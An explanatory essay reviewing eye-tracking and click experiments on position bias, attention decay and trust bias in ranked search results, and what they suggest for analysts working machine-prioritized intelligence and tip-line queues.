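# Position bias and attention decay down ranked lists, and what they predict for analysts working machine-prioritized queues

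## Ranked lists and the problem of reading attention from clicks

A ranked list is a set of items that a person or, more often, a program has put in order of expected usefulness, with the most promising at the top. Search engines rank web pages, online shops rank products, and a growing number of workplaces give their staff ranked lists of things to deal with, such as tips from the public. People look mostly at the top of such lists and tend to think well of what they find there. Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list, apart from its content, on whether people look at it or choose it.

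Most ranking systems compute a score for each candidate item and then sort the items by score. The score is based on information such as how many of the searcher's words appear in a page, how recent the page is, and how many people opened it last week. Engineers wrote the scoring rule by hand in older systems, but in most current ones a machine-learning model derives it from examples, which may be paid assessors' verdicts or records of what earlier users clicked. A search engine scores items against the user's typed query, while a recommender, the kind of system behind a news feed, usually has no query and scores items against what it has recorded about the user.

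The score is an estimate of relevance, or how well an item meets the reader's need, regardless of its rank. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article on recommenders for intelligence analysts, points out that no universal measure of relevance exists, because it depends on the reader's goals and circumstances, which a computer cannot observe directly. A patient worried about side effects and a pharmacist checking a dose may search for the same medicine but need different pages. The system therefore has to use stand-ins for relevance, and a very common one is the click.

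Designers put the most relevant items first because readers have limited time and usually start at the top. If someone gives up after five items, those five should be the best available. The usual measures of ranking quality reflect this by giving a relevant page more weight at rank 1 than at rank 8. Readers, in turn, look at the top because designers put the best items there. Both habits are sensible, but together they make readers' behaviour hard to interpret.

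### Why a click count is ambiguous

Clicks are attractive evidence because they cost almost nothing to collect, arrive in enormous numbers, and don't require interrupting readers with questions. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, an early study of how people use Google's results, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", a judgment that has held up well. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, also called click logs invaluable and biased, and identified presentation order as a key source of the bias.

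Clicks alone can't show how much of a ranked list people read, because different behavior can produce the same counts. Suppose a recipe site lists ten lentil soups, and over a week the soup at rank 1 gets 400 clicks while the soup at rank 6 gets 40. Every visitor may have read all ten descriptions, and the first soup may be ten times as appealing. The two soups may instead be equally appealing, with every visitor reading the first description but only one in ten reaching the sixth. Or visitors may have read both descriptions and chosen the first soup because they assumed the site had put its best recipe on top.

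Collecting more data does not help. After a year the counts would be roughly 20,000 and 2,000, and the same explanations would fit them equally well. Improving the ranking, if anything, makes the problem worse, because rank and relevance then go together more closely and their effects are harder to tell apart. It helps to show the same item at different ranks and compare how often people click it. Researchers have since done this in swap experiments on live search engines.

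Confusing an item's position with its quality does more harm when a system uses clicks to update its ranking than when someone only wants to know what is popular. An item that starts near the top by luck gets clicks because of its position, the system treats those clicks as a sign of quality, and the item stays near the top. The research field of unbiased learning to rank tries to break this loop. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) states the field's premise that a system cannot correctly learn the true relevance of items from clicks unless it explicitly models the biases.

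### Examined, judged, chosen

To choose an item from a list, a reader has to examine it, judge it, and then act on that judgment. Rank can interfere with more than one of these steps, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them.

Examination is the act of looking at an item closely enough to judge it. A student scrolling through forty rooms to let who stops at the twelfth because her bus has come never considers the other twenty-eight, however cheap or sunny they are. The letting site's log records that she loaded the page and which rooms she clicked, but usually not which descriptions she read, so researchers have turned to eye-tracking cameras. Examination probability, also called propensity, is the chance that a reader examines the item at a given rank. Researchers often state it relative to rank 1. Attention decay is the fall in examination probability from the top of a list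 to the bottom.

The probability of examination falls to zero for items that are never shown. If a site shows only its top fifty rooms, nobody examines the fifty-first. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally treated this as a separate problem, item-selection bias. The distinction matters in practice because an item with a small chance of examination will eventually get a few clicks, which can be corrected for that small chance, while an item below the cut-off gets no clicks from which to estimate how readers would have responded.

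Rank also affects how people judge the items they examine. Trust bias is the tendency to judge an examined item as better because it is ranked high. For example, a visitor to a strange town reads the first two descriptions in an app's list of restaurants with equal care and finds them about equally good, but decides that the first must be better because the app put it first. Joachims and colleagues used the term for the trust that searchers place in the search engine's ability to estimate relevance. The same tendency leads people to judge a low-ranked item more harshly than they would if it were at the top.

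This kind of trust is often reasonable, since a decent ranking carries information and a visitor may know nothing else about the restaurants. But a click based on that trust is poor evidence about the restaurant, because it partly repeats the ranking and adds little new information.

People also judge an item by the items around it, so a mediocre one looks better among poor ones. Joachims and colleagues called this "quality bias", but "quality-of-context bias" is clearer because the quality in question is that of the surrounding items. The effect is easy to mistake for an effect of rank because an item's neighbours usually change when its rank does.

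The reader's choice may be a click, a purchase, or a decision to pass a report to a colleague. In the simplest models, a reader who has examined a relevant item will click on it. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) disputes this because readers have limited patience and one good result typically satisfies their need. Someone who wants a pharmacy's opening hours may see three pages that give them and open only one, leaving two relevant pages examined but unclicked. So there are at least three possible reasons for the absence of a click: the reader never saw the item, saw it and thought little of it, or thought well of it but had no further use for it.

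Many papers on learning to rank use "position bias" only for the effect of rank on whether a reader examines an item, and treat trust bias as separate. The broader sense, which covers every effect of position on looking or choosing, is better for comparing different kinds of reader, because an observer nearly always sees the total effect first and then has to separate it into its parts.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If good items at rank 60 go unread, more staff, a shorter list or an occasional shuffle will get some of them read. Those changes do little for an item that someone read but dismissed because of its rank. In that case, hiding the rank or score until the reader has formed a view may help.

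### The analyst's queue

A prioritized queue is a list of cases, reports or leads that a machine has ranked by score and that staff work through from the top. Suppose that 900 intercepted messages, embassy cables, informant reports and social media posts reach an intelligence office overnight. A model scores each one by how likely it is to matter. Six analysts start at the top of the list, read each item, and dismiss it, file it or escalate it. By evening they have reached item 350. New items have arrived all day, and those with high scores have gone in above lower-scoring items that were already waiting. The item ranked 640th in the morning is now 700th and may move further down tomorrow.

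Offices have this problem because they collect more than they can read. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the "traffic" queues of American analysts as far beyond what they can process, and proposes that AI tools find the most useful items and bring them forward. The idea dates back to at least 2003, when SIDToday's *Technology to Help Transcribers*, an item in an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described planned software that would score recorded voice files by criteria set by senior analysts, so that junior language analysts would spend their time on the most promising recordings. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported this September that the agency still wants this kind of help.

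Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, call such tools information prioritization systems and distinguish two errors they can make. Ranking a worthless item too high wastes analyst time, which an office can count. The RAND team found no defensible way to quantify the loss when a system ranks a valuable item too low. They also show that which of two systems is better can depend on how much of the output analysts have time to review. A system's performance therefore depends partly on the reader's behaviour, which an agency misses if it tests only the software.

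The clearest public example of a machine-prioritized queue is the FBI's tip line, though it is closer to police work than to classified analysis. The bureau receives about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024), and MeriTalk reported an official's account of a record day with more than 7,000. According to an undated US Department of Justice inventory of its AI systems, an algorithm scores the tips and puts the highest-priority ones first in the queue for human review. A version dated 2023 adds that the score predicts the probability that a tip has "lead value", for instance that it will lead to a referral to another agency or that it contains a threat to life. The model learned to predict this from complaint reviewers' past decisions.

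Examining and judging are easy to distinguish in this system. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* reports that, according to FBI officials, a human assesses every tip. If so, a low score on a phone call delays examination but doesn't prevent it. It is unclear whether examiners read low-scored calls as carefully as others. For social media posts, however, the 2023 inventory states that only those above a threshold go forward for review, so a post below it is never examined. FedScoop also obtained a 2019 internal email in which an FBI computer specialist warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to "catch everything" and mentioned two tips that the new workflow would have closed.

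Reviewers' past decisions in the training data are the tip line's equivalent of clicks. If the FBI retrains the model on decisions reviewers made while working from the scored queue, any tendency to take high-scored tips more seriously will carry into the next set of scores. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* describes a similar danger among analysts who share a recommender. Each analyst opens the top reports, the system counts every opening in those reports' favour, and the whole community may drift towards one report or topic.

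Some material always goes unread, whether or not a machine ranks it. Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* relays an official finding that from 2006 to 2008 the FBI did not review 31 percent of the electronic files it had collected for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and criminal investigations. A machine-ordered queue systematically changes which items go unread, so the same kinds of item may end up near the bottom every day.

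The case of Salman Abedi, who bombed the Manchester Arena in 2017, illustrates both sorts of failure, although no ranked list is known to have played a part. MI5, the British security service, failed to examine him in time. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *2017 Attacks Report Press Notice* (2018) says MI5 had flagged him for review, but its systems moved too slowly and the review had not taken place when he attacked. MI5 also misjudged material it already had. In the months before the attack, it twice received intelligence about him whose significance it did not fully appreciate, according to the BBC's *Manchester Arena attack 'could have been stopped'*. A faster queue would have helped with the review but might not have helped MI5 interpret the intelligence correctly.

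How analysts spread their attention over such queues is mostly hidden from outsiders. In *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, Privacy International had to infer from limited public information even that British agencies are likely using AI to pick out key material. The detailed measurements of attention come from people searching the web, shopping and scrolling through feeds. According to *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, corrections for position bias developed in other fields should prove adequate for intelligence. The methods may transfer, but they rely on estimates of reader behavior, and estimates taken from web searchers describe people who can leave as soon as they have one good answer. An analyst on shift is paid to keep reading and may have to answer for an item left unread far down the queue. It is an open question whether analysts' attention falls away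 as steeply, and whether they are any less inclined to believe that the top-ranked items deserve their place.

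## Where people look on a results page

An eye tracker is a camera that films the pupil and a small reflection on the cornea while someone uses a screen. After a short calibration, software uses the positions of the two to work out where the person is looking. Calibration fails for some people, so studies commonly lose a few participants.

When people read a page, their eyes rest on one spot, then jump to another. Joachims and colleagues define a fixation as a stable gaze lasting roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. The jumps take 40 to 50 milliseconds, and people probably take in very little during them. To find out which results someone viewed, researchers draw an invisible box around each result's title, snippet and web address and count the fixations inside it. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer 2007 article on the same experiment,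 Joachims, Granka and colleagues counted a result as viewed if at least one fixation fell in its box.

A quarter of a second of gaze is enough to count a result as viewed and to read a few words, but often not to judge the result. Viewing figures therefore tend to overstate how much people examine, although eye trackers also miss the little that people pick up through peripheral vision.

The figures also depend on choices that differ between laboratories. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, counted fixations of at least 80 milliseconds, while *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (2025) excludes those under 100. Equipment adds error too. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, required calibration to within 0.5 to 0.8 degrees, or six to nine millimetres on the screen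 at their viewing distance of 65 centimetres, which is about a line of text. The shape of a curve within one study is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of percentages across studies.

Gaze is decent evidence of what someone examined but poor evidence of what they thought of it. People usually think about what they are looking at, but a recording of their gaze doesn't show whether they are interested or puzzled. Allawati and colleagues found that participants spent longer on the ranked results when they rated them as less relevant (a correlation of −0.33), probably because people stop looking once they find a good result.

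### Views and clicks by rank

The most useful early data come from the first phase of the experiment by Joachims and colleagues. They recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates, gave them ten questions to answer with Google, and got usable recordings from 29. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students typed their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page. Software removed all ads from Google's results but, in this phase, did not change their order.

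The students viewed the results at ranks 1 and 2 almost equally often, and views fell faster below rank 2. Yet far more of their first clicks went to rank 1 than to rank 2. Failure to look at the second result can't explain most of that gap. The remaining explanations are better results at rank 1 and trust bias. The team tried to separate the two by secretly rearranging the results in a second phase.

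*Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (Granka, Joachims and Gay, 2004) is an earlier, shorter account. It reports 36 recruits and 26 usable recordings, but the average age, the numbers of men and women and the eye tracker are the same, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It adds the average time people spent on each result, which was nearly equal for ranks 1 and 2 and dropped sharply after that. The students took 7.78 seconds on average to choose a result, and up to 11 seconds on the hardest questions. That is enough time for perhaps 25 fixations across the whole page.

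The near-tie at the top may be specific to those students and that page. Wu and colleagues (2020), whose figures Allawati and colleagues reproduce, measured how people divided their viewing time among ten ordinary results. Rank 1 got 31 percent, rank 2 got 21 percent, and rank 3 got 16 percent. Ranks 8 to 10 together got about 4 percent.

### The edge of the screen

Only the first five or six results fitted on the Cornell students' screens. Results below the bottom edge of the screen received substantially fewer views, with roughly equal attention across ranks 6 to 10. Granka and colleagues report that only one student clicked on rank 7, which often sat just below that edge. Attention dropped sharply again after rank 10, because the next result was on a new page.

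Joachims and colleagues infer that the students scanned the visible results quite thoroughly before scrolling, and that rank mattered less after that. A selection effect probably contributed too, because the students who scrolled were mostly those whom the first six results had not satisfied, and they had good reason to look through the rest. In this experiment, attention fell partly in steps, at the points where seeing more results took an extra action.

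A recent study by Allawati and colleagues found a similar imbalance. In late 2025, they recorded where 36 people in Melbourne looked on copies of Google pages that had an AI-written answer above ten ordinary results. About 44 percent of each page was visible without scrolling, and people looked at that part for four times as long as the rest. Fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts, so the difference came from people making fewer fixations lower down. The AI answer accounts for some of the difference, since it was at the top and people looked at it for longer than at all ten results together.

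Among the ten results, looking time per word fell from about 100 milliseconds at rank 1 to 36 milliseconds at rank 7, then rose to 54 milliseconds at rank 9. The number of people included in each average fell from 36 at rank 1 to 25 at rank 10. Looking time may have risen near the bottom because the smaller group who got that far were reading carefully.

### The order of scanning

On average, the Cornell students viewed the results from top to bottom. They reached the first two within two or three fixations, took noticeably longer to reach the third, and reached ranks 7 to 10 much later still. Joachims and colleagues also tabulated which results students had viewed before clicking at a given rank, as percentages of clicks.

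| Result viewed | Click on 1 | Click on 2 | Click on 3 | Click on 4 | Click on 5 | Click on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Rank 2 | 56.8 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 53.3 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Rank 3 | 30.2 | 47.6 | 95.7 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 45.5 |
| Rank 4 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 63.6 | 45.5 |
| Rank 5 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| Rank 6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33.3 | 18.2 | 81.8 |

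The diagonal gives a rough idea of the measurement error. For 9.4 percent of clicks on rank 1, the tracker had registered no earlier look at that result. People seldom click on something they haven't looked at, so most of those cases must be tracking errors or sideways glances.

Students viewed many more results above the one they clicked than below it. Before a click on rank 3, they had viewed rank 2 in 83 percent of cases and rank 4 in 48 percent. They looked at the result just below their choice about half the time, except at the edge of the screen, where the figure fell to 18 percent. The 2007 article links this to an earlier finding that most searchers go down the list and click the first result that looks promising enough, without looking much further.

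From the click log alone, it is fair to guess that a person who clicked on rank 3 had considered and rejected ranks 1 and 2, but that guess will sometimes be wrong, even allowing for tracker error. A click on rank 1 is even weaker evidence of a comparison, since in 43 percent of cases the tracker had recorded no look at rank 2. The figures for lower ranks are less reliable. Every number in the last two columns is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that each column is based on about eleven clicks.

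People move down the results page on average, but they often view results out of order. *The influence of task and gender on search and evaluation behavior* (Lorigo, Pan and colleagues, 2006), a study by largely the same team, found that people viewed about three results per page and followed strict rank order in only about a fifth of cases. Someone who looks at rank 2, then rank 1, then rank 4 has broken the order but still moved broadly downwards. Viewing habits also differ between people. In *Individual Differences In Gaze Patterns For Web Search*, Dumais, Buscher and Cutrell tracked gaze over the whole page, including ads and related searches, and sorted searchers into groups with distinct habits.

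### What layout changes

Search marketers call the early pattern the "golden triangle" because fixations clustered in the upper left corner of the page. Bruce Clay's *Google SERP Eye-Tracking*, a marketing agency's article, traces it to a 2005 study of 30 people, when a search engine results page (SERP) was little more than ten blue links. Pages then filled up with maps, pictures and boxes. MarketingProfs' *Eye-Tracking Study* reports on 53 people in Canada who did 43 common searches on desktop computers. The top ordinary result still got about a third of the clicks, much as in 2005, but fewer people looked at it, and they looked for less time. Ranks 2 to 4 had gained clicks. Views and clicks at the top can evidently change separately, so a steady click rate doesn't prove that people are still looking in the same places.

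On richer pages, an item's appearance affects attention as well as its position. Out of My Gord's *Just in Time for Christmas* (2019) quotes eye-tracking work in which people no longer looked straight down the page, because striking elements drew their eyes to the results beside them. A plausible explanation, which the post offers only as conjecture, is that searchers with different purposes scan the same page differently. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) found something similar in product lists. Fixations generally declined from the start of the list towards the middle, but products with an unusual feature caught people's attention sooner, and so did their immediate neighbours. An item can therefore gain attention because of the item next to it, even if its own rank and content stay the same.

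The item at the top of the page does not always get the most attention. According to Allawati and colleagues, Buscher and colleagues found in 2010 that the first ranked result attracted more attention than the ads above it. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results*, which covers 2,776 pages with ads, display ads drew a much larger share of fixations than earlier work had suggested.

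Allawati and colleagues still found the golden triangle, with the AI answer now in its corner. Their evidence is a heat map of everyone's combined fixations, which can show a triangle even if few individuals scanned the page that way. Their test pages were also fairly plain, so the same shape may not appear on pages crowded with pictures and product boxes.

A phone's first screen holds only a few results, so people have to scroll sooner. Ads at the top get a larger share of people's attention on a phone than on a desktop, probably because they fill so much of that first screen. Researchers have studied phones much less than desktops, and it is less certain how attention declines over many short screens.

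A grid layout changes the pattern more than any of these. Kammerer and Gerjets asked students to research two treatments for Bechterew's disease, an inflammatory disease of the spine, using nine search results for each. Forty students saw the results in a list and forty saw them in a three-by-three grid. When the most trustworthy sources came first, list users looked at an average of 2.85 results before their first click, and grid users looked at 4.48. By then, 5 percent of the list users had inspected eight or nine results, compared with 40 percent of the grid users.

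Of the 40 grid users, 26 viewed the results in an order that resembled neither reading by rows nor reading by columns, nine leaned towards columns, and only five kept closely to rows. Nobody had told them that the grid was ranked, and Kammerer and Gerjets suspect that the benefit would shrink if people knew. They also think that the upper rows of a larger grid might again get most of the attention. A grid seems to spread attention partly by hiding the ranking, which is a disadvantage when the ranking is good.

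### Who was searching, and for what

Lewandowski and Kammerer (2021), in *Factors influencing viewing behaviour on search engine results pages*, reviewed 41 eye-tracking studies. They found robust results for some factors that might affect viewing but inconclusive results for many others, and they called for larger samples. Studies typically have around thirty participants, most of them students. The Cornell students were more experienced searchers than average, by the researchers' estimate.

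The tasks probably matter more than the students' age. Most of the Cornell questions had one right answer, and students who disliked the results could type a new query. They averaged 1.9 queries per question and clicked on about 0.9 results per query. Kammerer and Gerjets' students had to weigh up competing treatments, could not change the query, and had four minutes for each list. They opened about half of all the results. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the task alone, but it would be a mistake to assume that attention always declines as steeply as it does among people looking up a fact.

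People have continued to look more at higher-ranked results through two decades of page redesigns, and there is little reason to doubt this pattern. How steeply attention falls with rank depends on how much fits on the screen, what else is on the page and what the reader is trying to do. These experiments used short lists, mostly of nine or ten results to a page, so they provide almost no direct measurements of attention at rank 60, let alone rank 600.

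## Experiments that swap or reverse the order of results

An experimenter can test how much a result's position affects its clicks by moving it elsewhere on the page and comparing its clicks in the two positions. The result's content stays the same, so any change must come from its new rank or its new neighbours.

With an eye tracker, researchers can test why a demoted result loses clicks. Suppose a good result loses half its clicks when it moves from rank 1 to rank 2. If only half as many people look at it, the drop in attention explains the loss. If as many people look at it but only half as many click, rank has influenced the choice itself, perhaps because people trust the search engine's order. Researchers have to hide the swap from participants, who would have no reason to trust the order if they knew about it.

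### Swapping the first two results

For the second phase of their Cornell experiment, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and gave them the same ten questions. This time a server between the students and Google could rearrange the results. The team got usable eye-tracking data from 16 students. Six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected tampering.

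Separate judges then ordered the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. The table covers the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. Students in the first phase had viewed those two results about equally often.

| Order shown | Better result at rank 1: clicks it won | Better result at rank 2: clicks it won | Judged equal: clicks on rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
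| Google's own | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 10 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 | 11 of 14 |

If rank had no influence, students would have clicked the result that the judges preferred equally often at either rank, but they clicked it more often at rank 1. The swapped group helps to test another explanation for this difference, which is that Google's first result may be much better when it is the better one, while the second may only ever be slightly better. In that group, Google's first result was shown at rank 2, and even when the judges also preferred it, students clicked the result at rank 1 more often. When the judges saw no difference between the two results, 20 of the 24 clicks across both groups went to rank 1.

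The 2005 paper concluded from these counts that the students trusted Google's ranking. In their longer 2007 article, Joachims and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that position substantially influences clicks and conjectured that trust is the reason. The later wording is better because the counts include students who clicked rank 1 without looking at rank 2. In the first phase, the tracker had recorded a look at rank 2 before only 57 percent of clicks on rank 1. If the same share held in the second phase, then among students who had looked at both results, the better one got the click about nine times in ten when it was at rank 1 and about half the time when it was at rank 2. This correction is crude, since people probably look at the second result more often when the first is poor. Still, it suggests that not looking at rank 2 explains part of the gap but leaves much of it unexplained.

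### Turning the page upside down

A swap moves a result by only one place, whereas the reversed condition moved Google's first result to the bottom of the page, where students had to scroll to see it. These students looked further down the page than those who saw the normal order, and the average position of the results they clicked was 4.03 instead of 2.66. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if they had chosen by position alone, and risen to about 8.3 if they had clicked the same results as students who saw the normal order. It rose about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.3. Students in the reversed condition also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

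Students who clicked below the top result seem to have judged well. When they skipped a higher result and clicked a lower one on the reversed pages, the judges agreed with that preference 83 percent of the time, about as often as two judges agreed with each other. Reversing the order mostly affected how far down the list students clicked.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) almost certainly describes the same sessions, since the team and the three conditions are the same, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that students who got a degraded ranking scrutinized it more closely but still succeeded less often at their tasks, which means the order did more than steer them between equally useful pages.

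Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, independently ran a similar experiment at University College Dublin, without an eye tracker. They balanced normal and reversed lists across the trials. They paid 30 science students to answer 16 computing questions, such as who invented Java, on a copy of Google that returned stored results. All the students thought they were using Google. The figures are percentages of first clicks.

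| | Shown first | Shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first result | 70 | 10 |
| Google's tenth result | 41 | 2 |

Content mattered, because Google's first result drew more first clicks than its tenth did at the same rank, whether that was rank 1 or rank 10. Position mattered at least as much. Rank 1 kept more than half of its usual share of first clicks even when it held the worst of the ten results. Google's ninth result rose from 2 percent of first clicks to 13 percent when it moved up to rank 2, while results in the middle of the list got similar shares in both orders.

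These students could have told the results apart if they had read them all. The researchers asked fourteen other students to rank a sample of the same results, shown in random order, and their average ranking closely matched Google's. The Dublin data can't show how many of the people who didn't choose the best result at the bottom of the page ever saw it.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski got rather different results when they repeated the Cornell design in Hamburg in April 2016, with 25 students, ten new tasks and plain pages of ten results. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* reports that reversing the order again made people look harder. They spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page, versus 16.5 seconds on a normal one, and made well over twice as many fixations. But many more of them found what they wanted. Google's first result drew about 80 percent of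 first clicks in its normal place, 55 percent at rank 2 and 50 percent at rank 10, where the Dublin students had given it 10 percent.

In the Hamburg team's statistical analysis, position affected how often students looked at a result more than relevance did. Relevance had a much stronger effect than position on how often they clicked it, though the effect of position was still significant. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that searchers had become more capable over ten years, and that their own students, most of whom were studying library and information subjects, may have learned about web searching in class.

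Two features of the design probably contributed as well. The Hamburg students, unlike those at Cornell, could not type a new query, so anyone who disliked the top results had little choice but to read on. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task. The researchers consider this better than using outside judges, and in one way it is, because relevance depends on the person searching. But someone who has just found the answer on a page will tend to rate that page highly, so the students' ratings are more closely tied to their clicks than an outsider's would be. The finding that relevance decided the clicks is therefore less secure than the finding that half of the students' first clicks went to the best result, which was at the very bottom of the page.

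### Good results that people saw and passed over

In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell moved one result rather than reversing the whole list. They gave 18 people, aged 18 to 50, twelve search tasks with a ready-made query for each, and placed the best result, the target, at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8 of a page from Microsoft's MSN Search. Six tasks were navigational, which meant finding a particular website, and six were informational, which meant finding a fact that might be on any site. Across participants, each task appeared with its target at all six ranks, so easy tasks could not be concentrated at one rank. The table gives the percentage of people who looked at the target and the percentage who clicked it.

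| Rank of the target | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational: looked | 100 | 89 | 72 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Navigational: clicked | 78 | 83 | 39 | 33 | 33 | 22 |
| Informational: looked | 94 | 94 | 89 | 44 | 39 | 22 |
| Informational: clicked | 89 | 33 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 0 |

The informational rows show the difference between looking and choosing more clearly than anything in the Cornell data. When the target moved from rank 1 to rank 2, 17 of 18 people still looked at it, but the number who clicked it fell from 16 to 6. At rank 4, 16 people looked and three clicked. Failure to look can explain very little of this drop in clicks. It explains much more further down the list, since only four people looked at the target at rank 8 and none of them clicked it.

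People sensed that something was wrong with the pages. They looked at an average of about six results when the target was at rank 8 and three and a half when it was at rank 1. But when the target was at rank 4 or below, they still clicked the first result 46 percent of the time. They typed a new query without clicking anything in 15 percent of those cases in navigational tasks, and almost never in informational tasks.

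Guan and Cutrell think this happens because people trust the search engine's ranking over their own sense of what is relevant. They cite two findings: people often lingered on the target in informational tasks without clicking it, and participants strongly agreed in a questionnaire that they expect to find what they want in the top five results. But lingering shows only that the target interested people, not that they thought it was the best result and overruled that opinion. People can easily recognize a homepage from its title and address, but they can seldom tell from a snippet whether a page contains a particular fact. If several results look plausible, trying the top one first takes a click and a few seconds.

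### Trust, or the first result that will do

People can favour the top of a list without trusting the ranking. Someone who satisfices, reading downwards and taking the first result that seems good enough, will click high-ranked results because they come first. Satisficing would produce much of what the Cornell and Dublin experiments found, including the tendency to go further down the list when the top results are poor.

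Satisficing and trust in the ranking predict different behavior once a person has looked at a result. A pure satisficer accepts any result that is good enough, and rank only determines whether they reach it. Trust would make people more likely to accept the same result at rank 1 than at rank 4.

There is decent evidence that many people satisfice when they search. Klöckner and colleagues tracked people's gaze on a Google page in 2004 and found that 65 percent took the results in turn and decided on each one immediately. Only 15 percent looked at the whole list before clicking, and the rest mixed the two strategies. *Predictive Modeling of First-Click Behavior in Web-Search*, by O'Brien, Keane and Smyth, reports those figures and uses the Dublin clicks to compare two simple models. Both models started from an automatic score of how promising each result looked. The threshold model clicked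 the first result down the list that scored above 0.1, while the comparison model clicked the result with the highest score. The threshold model predicted 61 percent of first clicks on normal lists and 34 percent on reversed lists, compared with 25 and 9 percent for the comparison model.

So satisficing describes the Dublin students better than careful comparison does. But the modelling didn't test a simpler rule, which always predicts a click on rank 1. Going by the click shares that Keane and colleagues published, that rule would have been right about 70 percent of the time on normal lists and 41 percent on reversed ones, more often than the threshold model of satisficing in both cases. The modelling therefore gives no reason to prefer satisficing over simple trust in the top result as an explanation.

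Keane and colleagues also describe a 2006 study from the Dublin group in which O'Brien and Keane found that people still preferred early items when search results were presented as simple text lists. If people favoured the top results because they trusted Google, removing Google's appearance should have weakened that preference. However, people may assume that any list of search results is in order of merit, whoever made it, so the finding is stronger evidence against trust in a particular company as the explanation than against trust in ranking generally.

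Even the "worst" result may have been useful. Google's tenth result for a question about who invented Java may well name the inventor, and if it does, clicking it was a reasonable choice. Two studies that Schultheiß and colleagues review support this suspicion. Schaer and colleagues found in 2016 that people judged top-ranked results only slightly more relevant than results from far down the ranking, and Bar-Ilan and colleagues found in 2009 that people only slightly preferred a search engine's original order to an artificial one. The Dublin raters agreed on which results were better, but they only ranked them by preference, so a result they placed tenth could still have answered the question.

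Pure satisficing doesn't easily explain the results of the informational tasks in Guan and Cutrell's experiment. A strict satisficer who reached the target at rank 2 would already have rejected rank 1, and should then have clicked the target about as readily as people did when it came first. Only 6 of the 17 people who looked at it there clicked it. A looser version of satisficing could explain this. Someone may glance at the second result, find both acceptable, and click the first because it is first. On that account, people have no strong reason to pick the second result, but they don't believe the first is better. Clicks and gaze can hardly distinguish that indifference from mild trust in the ranking, so doing so takes a different kind of measurement.

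### Asking people what they think of a result

The simplest test is to ask people how good a result is and see whether their answers depend on its rank. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, did this in three online experiments with 3,196 people in the United States. The questions were about Covid-19, including whether vaccines were safe for children. Each participant saw a page of ten results in random order, most or all of them accurate. After scrolling to the bottom and clicking the result they would choose, participants saw the page again with one result highlighted and rated its trustworthiness on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, each participant rated three results.

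As usual, the odds that people would click an accurate result fell with rank, by 16 percent for each step down the list, so the odds at rank 10 were about a fifth of those at rank 1. But rank had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people rated the results, whether or not they had clicked them, or on how relevant they said the results were. The outcome was the same when the researchers attached unfamiliar sources to the results and when they chose questions on which medical opinion was divided.

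This is the most direct evidence on trust bias, and it is negative. Williams-Ceci and colleagues argue that earlier studies treated clicks as a proxy for trust without measuring trust itself, and they call the title of Pan and colleagues' article misleading for that reason. They think convenience is a more likely explanation for the clicks.

Another of their manipulations points to the same conclusion. In the third experiment, some participants saw a banner warning that the reputations of the results' sources were unknown. The banner lowered the ratings of accurate results by about a quarter of a point. If people click high-ranked results because they trust the search engine, the warning should make them rely on rank less. The odds of a click fell by 14 percent per rank with the warning and 17 percent without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, the warning was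 about sources, and a person can doubt the sources while still assuming that the best of them are at the top.

The question is still open. Asking people about one highlighted result makes them think about it harder than they would while skimming a page, which could hide a small effect of rank. The accurate results mostly deserved similar ratings, and nobody had to act on what they chose. People may also use rank to decide what to open without forming any opinion about the item, in which case lower-ranked results would still be opened less often, even if people rated them just as highly.

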